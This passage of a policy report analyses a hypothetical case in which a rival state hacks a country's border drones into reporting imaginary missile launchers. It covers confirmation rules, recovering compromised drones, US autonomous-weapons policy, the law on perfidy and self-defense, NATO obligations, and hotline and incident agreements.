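
### Confirmation before firing

A second source helps even if Ardovia doesn't know how Belmark got in, but checking it takes time. The earlier examples assumed a report that was 41% likely to be true, 40 deaths in the town if real launchers fired, 10 deaths across the border if Ardovia fired by mistake, and 250 more expected deaths from the risk of war. This example also assumes that firing at once would save the town from any real launchers, and that checking takes ten minutes, during which real launchers would have a 30% chance of firing. The second source is as accurate as the one in the earlier example.

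| Expected deaths | Fire at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the immediate deaths | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Counting the risk of war as well | 153 | 14 |

The risk of war is a very strong reason for a commander to wait, but a commander who considers only the immediate deaths will see no reason to. A government that wants its officers to wait should therefore order them to in advance, for example by forbidding fire across the border on a single sensor's report. It could make an exception for launchers that have already fired, since the explosions would confirm that the launchers exist.

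The second source should preferably be of a different kind, such as a patrol that can get close enough to recognize a wooden launcher.

### When a drone behaves oddly

Operators decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact will fly home, circle, land or continue its mission. Flying home is sensible after an ordinary radio fault, but a drone with a false position may fly into another country while trying to return. Near a border, a more cautious rule would have the drone turn onto a compass heading away from the border and mark every later report as unfit for targeting. The crew would also warn their own air defenses and cancel the drone's identification code. Their side might then shoot down a drone that only had a broken radio, but this would be a minor loss if the drone was small and unarmed.

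Ardovia then has to stop trusting the suspect drone without discarding reports from all the others. It can start by also treating as suspect the drones that share that drone's software version, keys or ground station, because an attacker who got into one could most easily have reached those. Staff can trace everything on the fused map that came from these drones and mark it as doubtful, including items that seem to confirm one another. The drones can keep flying if staff use their reports only to decide where to send another sensor.

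Before trusting a drone again, engineers should reload its software from a clean copy and change its keys. A successful test flight isn't enough, since a hacked drone can behave normally.

Reloading the software destroys evidence, so the engineers should first copy the drone's memory, the original footage and the records of its radio and navigation signals, and keep the copies on a machine outside the network. Ardovia could also publish a hash of the files that same night. A hash is a short number calculated from the files, and it would change if anyone altered them. It reveals nothing about their contents, but months later Ardovia could use it to show that it had not invented the evidence since then. Belmark could still say that Ardovia had forged the files before publishing the hash.

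### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The weapons must work against adversaries who adapt, and any AI in them must resist spoofing and adversarial attacks. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and hacking as well as ordinary faults, so developers must plan for deception. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases.

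However, the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or unguided munitions. It therefore wouldn't cover an American unit that made the same mistake with a drone like Ardovia's and ordinary artillery shells. It would cover an armed drone that picked out possible targets for its operator.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would extend oversight to AI that contributes to "advising on the use of lethal force", which could include Ardovia's recognition software. But much of an army's software advises somebody about targets, and senior officials could not quickly review everything a wider definition would cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

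On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version as of early December. The memorandum also sets a policy that no adversary should be able to disable or secretly modify any national security AI system, which would include unarmed drones. It leaves the methods to later guidance on testing and security.

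A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty update. He warned that adversaries might manipulate quickly fielded systems to cause friendly fire or kill civilians, because such an incident could lead an ally to end American access to its bases or airspace. The chance to break up an alliance gives an attacker a motive that Belmark lacks, and it may matter more than finding some guns.

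Senators have also tried to put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. It would require ways for people to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators tell a hack from a fault. The bill was still only a committee draft, and it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would check these systems against adaptive adversaries, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

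The Pentagon is concentrating on speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with a mission to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters could make it easier to set common rules for keys and lost drones, but the drones in a large, identical fleet would all have the same weaknesses.

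### Permitted ruses and forbidden perfidy

The law of war allows a good deal of deception. *I Spy* (2025), a post on West Point's legal blog Articles of War, cites the 1907 Hague Regulations, which permit ruses and measures for gathering information about the enemy. Decoys and false information are standard examples of ruses, so during a war Belmark could probably lawfully plant imaginary launchers in an enemy drone's feed.

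Perfidy is a narrower kind of deception, in which one side pretends that the law protects someone or something and then betrays the enemy's trust in that protection. Just Security reports universal agreement that customary law forbids killing or wounding the enemy this way. The imaginary launchers are not perfidy, because they give Ardovia a reason to shoot rather than to hold its fire.

Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a harder case. A surveillance AI classifies a convoy as medical because of its transponder codes, its movements and an entry in a register. A second system accepts the classification and holds fire, and the convoy then attacks. It is unclear whether an attacker can legally betray the trust of a machine. In a similar example, most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber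 operations, thought that deceiving the enemy's computer was enough, while others thought that a person had to be deceived. The majority view seems better suited to modern armies, because otherwise an attacker could escape the rule whenever the enemy had automated the decision.

The law also restricts the use of an enemy's insignia during an attack, and a hijacked drone carries its owner's markings. Belmark might well break this rule if it took over an Ardovian drone and crashed it into a barracks during a war, although the rule was written with uniforms and flags in mind.

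These rules apply in armed conflict, but Ardovia and Belmark were at peace when the hacking began. International law does not generally forbid spying in peacetime. Governments disagree about whether hacking another state's systems violates its sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that hacking can break.

### Responsibility for a diverted drone

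A state acts unlawfully if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. Just Security's analysis of the Baltic incidents finds that Russian military units almost certainly carried out the jamming and spoofing, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Whether Russia breached an obligation to Latvia is harder to settle. On one view, sending a drone into Latvia violates its sovereignty whatever Russia intended. On another, it does so only if Russia at least knew that the drones would probably go there. Each new incident makes it easier to argue that Russia knew.

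Ukraine could plead force majeure, meaning that an outside force it could not resist made compliance impossible. The plea fits when somebody else pushed the drone off course, but it is weaker if the government keeps sending drones along the same route after dozens have strayed.

The law is also unsettled about the protection owed to people on the ground. Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* notes that lawyers have paid little attention to how the law of war regulates jamming and spoofing. If diverting a drone counts as an attack, the side that does it must take precautions to protect civilians. A radio signal is not violent in itself, but an armed drone that falls on a town has foreseeable violent effects.

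In the scenario, Ardovia is responsible for its own shells. The standard articles on state responsibility, which a UN commission completed in 2001, make a state responsible for what it coerces another state to do, but have no matching rule for deception. Under the articles, an injured state's own willful or negligent contribution to the injury affects the compensation it is owed, so Ardovia might owe Belmark less if it could prove the hack.

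### Self-defense on a mistaken belief

The UN Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments think this includes an attack that is about to happen. Ardovia's commander believed an attack was about to happen, but lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on a reasonable mistake is lawful.

On the stricter view, Ardovia broke the law because there were no launchers. Lawyers who hold this view often cite the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after blaming Iran for attacks on ships, and the court rejected its claim of self-defense, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. Other lawyers argue that governments can act only on what they know, so an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse them. The law of war already judges individual commanders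 by the information reasonably available to them.

Governments sometimes avoid the question by paying without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, without accepting legal liability. Even on the more lenient view, a commander who skipped an available check would struggle to defend his mistake as reasonable.

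Belmark's reply raises a different disagreement, over how serious an attack must be to justify self-defense. The court has distinguished armed attacks from minor border incidents, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. The deaths of several guards are near the court's line between the two. But even after an armed attack, a state may use only the force it needs to defend itself, and may not retaliate as punishment. If Ardovia quickly says that the shelling was a mistake and has stopped, Belmark loses much of its legal justification for shelling the battery.

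### What NATO's Articles 4 and 5 require

If one of these drones comes down in a NATO country, that country can ask for talks under Article 4. The article requires members to consult whenever any of them believes its territory, independence or security is threatened, but it doesn't commit them to fight. Poland invoked Article 4 in September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace.

Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each member must then help with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The members have invoked it only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They make decisions by consensus, so one hijacked drone cannot automatically bring the alliance into a war. The members would have to agree that an armed attack had taken place, and they could easily disagree about a friendly country's drone that someone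 else had diverted. If Ardovia were a member, its allies might also point out that it had fired first.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

Rival states have some arrangements that Ardovia and Belmark could copy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 2025, the heads of military operations in India and Pakistan agreed by phone to stop fighting that had lasted several days.

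A hotline would be more useful with an agreement about what to report. The owner of a lost drone could tell its neighbor the type, the last known position and heading, and whether the drone was armed. In a 1971 agreement that is a close precedent for reporting deception, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise about border drones would oblige Ardovia to contact Belmark when it suspected a hack. But a rival could learn from a notice where to look for a secret aircraft, so Ardovia might want to send a notice only when a drone was about to cross the border.

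The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972, covers behavior rather than numbers of weapons. The two navies had been harassing each other's ships, sometimes causing collisions. They promised to keep clear of each other, not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over innocent passage much like the one over HMS Defender.

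A similar agreement for drones could set minimum distances from the border, ban mock attack runs and establish a signal for an aircraft out of control. It could also ban interference with the other side's reconnaissance in peacetime, but this would be much harder to enforce because a successful hack, unlike a ship coming too close, can't be seen.

Fujimoto and Benz describe the same difficulty for military AI generally. Inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable measurement shows how an AI system will behave. Fujimoto and Benz therefore discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, Ardovia and Belmark could tell each other that their forces never fire across the border on a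 drone's report alone. Neither could verify the other's statement, but each has its own reasons to follow such a rule.

### Whether rivals would use them

A government may refuse a call, as China did in February 2023 when the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. An officer who did answer might not know what his own intelligence service was doing, and a government that really had launchers on the road would deny it.

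A bare denial is weak evidence. Suppose Belmark always denies having launchers when it has none, and denies it 90% of the time when it has some. A denial then lowers the probability that Ardovia's report is true only from 41% to 39%.

Belmark could do better by offering something that a liar would rarely risk. For example, it could let a second Ardovian drone fly over the road undisturbed. Suppose it would allow this 60% of the time if there were no launchers but only 10% if there were some. The offer alone would then lower the probability that launchers were there to about 10%, and the flight would provide new evidence. This answers much of the objection, because Ardovia doesn't have to trust Belmark to learn something from the call. The 1972 agreement also worked reasonably well between governments that distrusted each other, and they signed it while the United States was bombing North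 Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Timing is the harder problem, because Ardovia's commander has about ten minutes. Belmark might also refuse an improvised flight even if it had nothing to hide, because the route could pass over its real positions. Before any crisis began, the two armies would therefore have to agree on permitted routes and on who may approve a flight.
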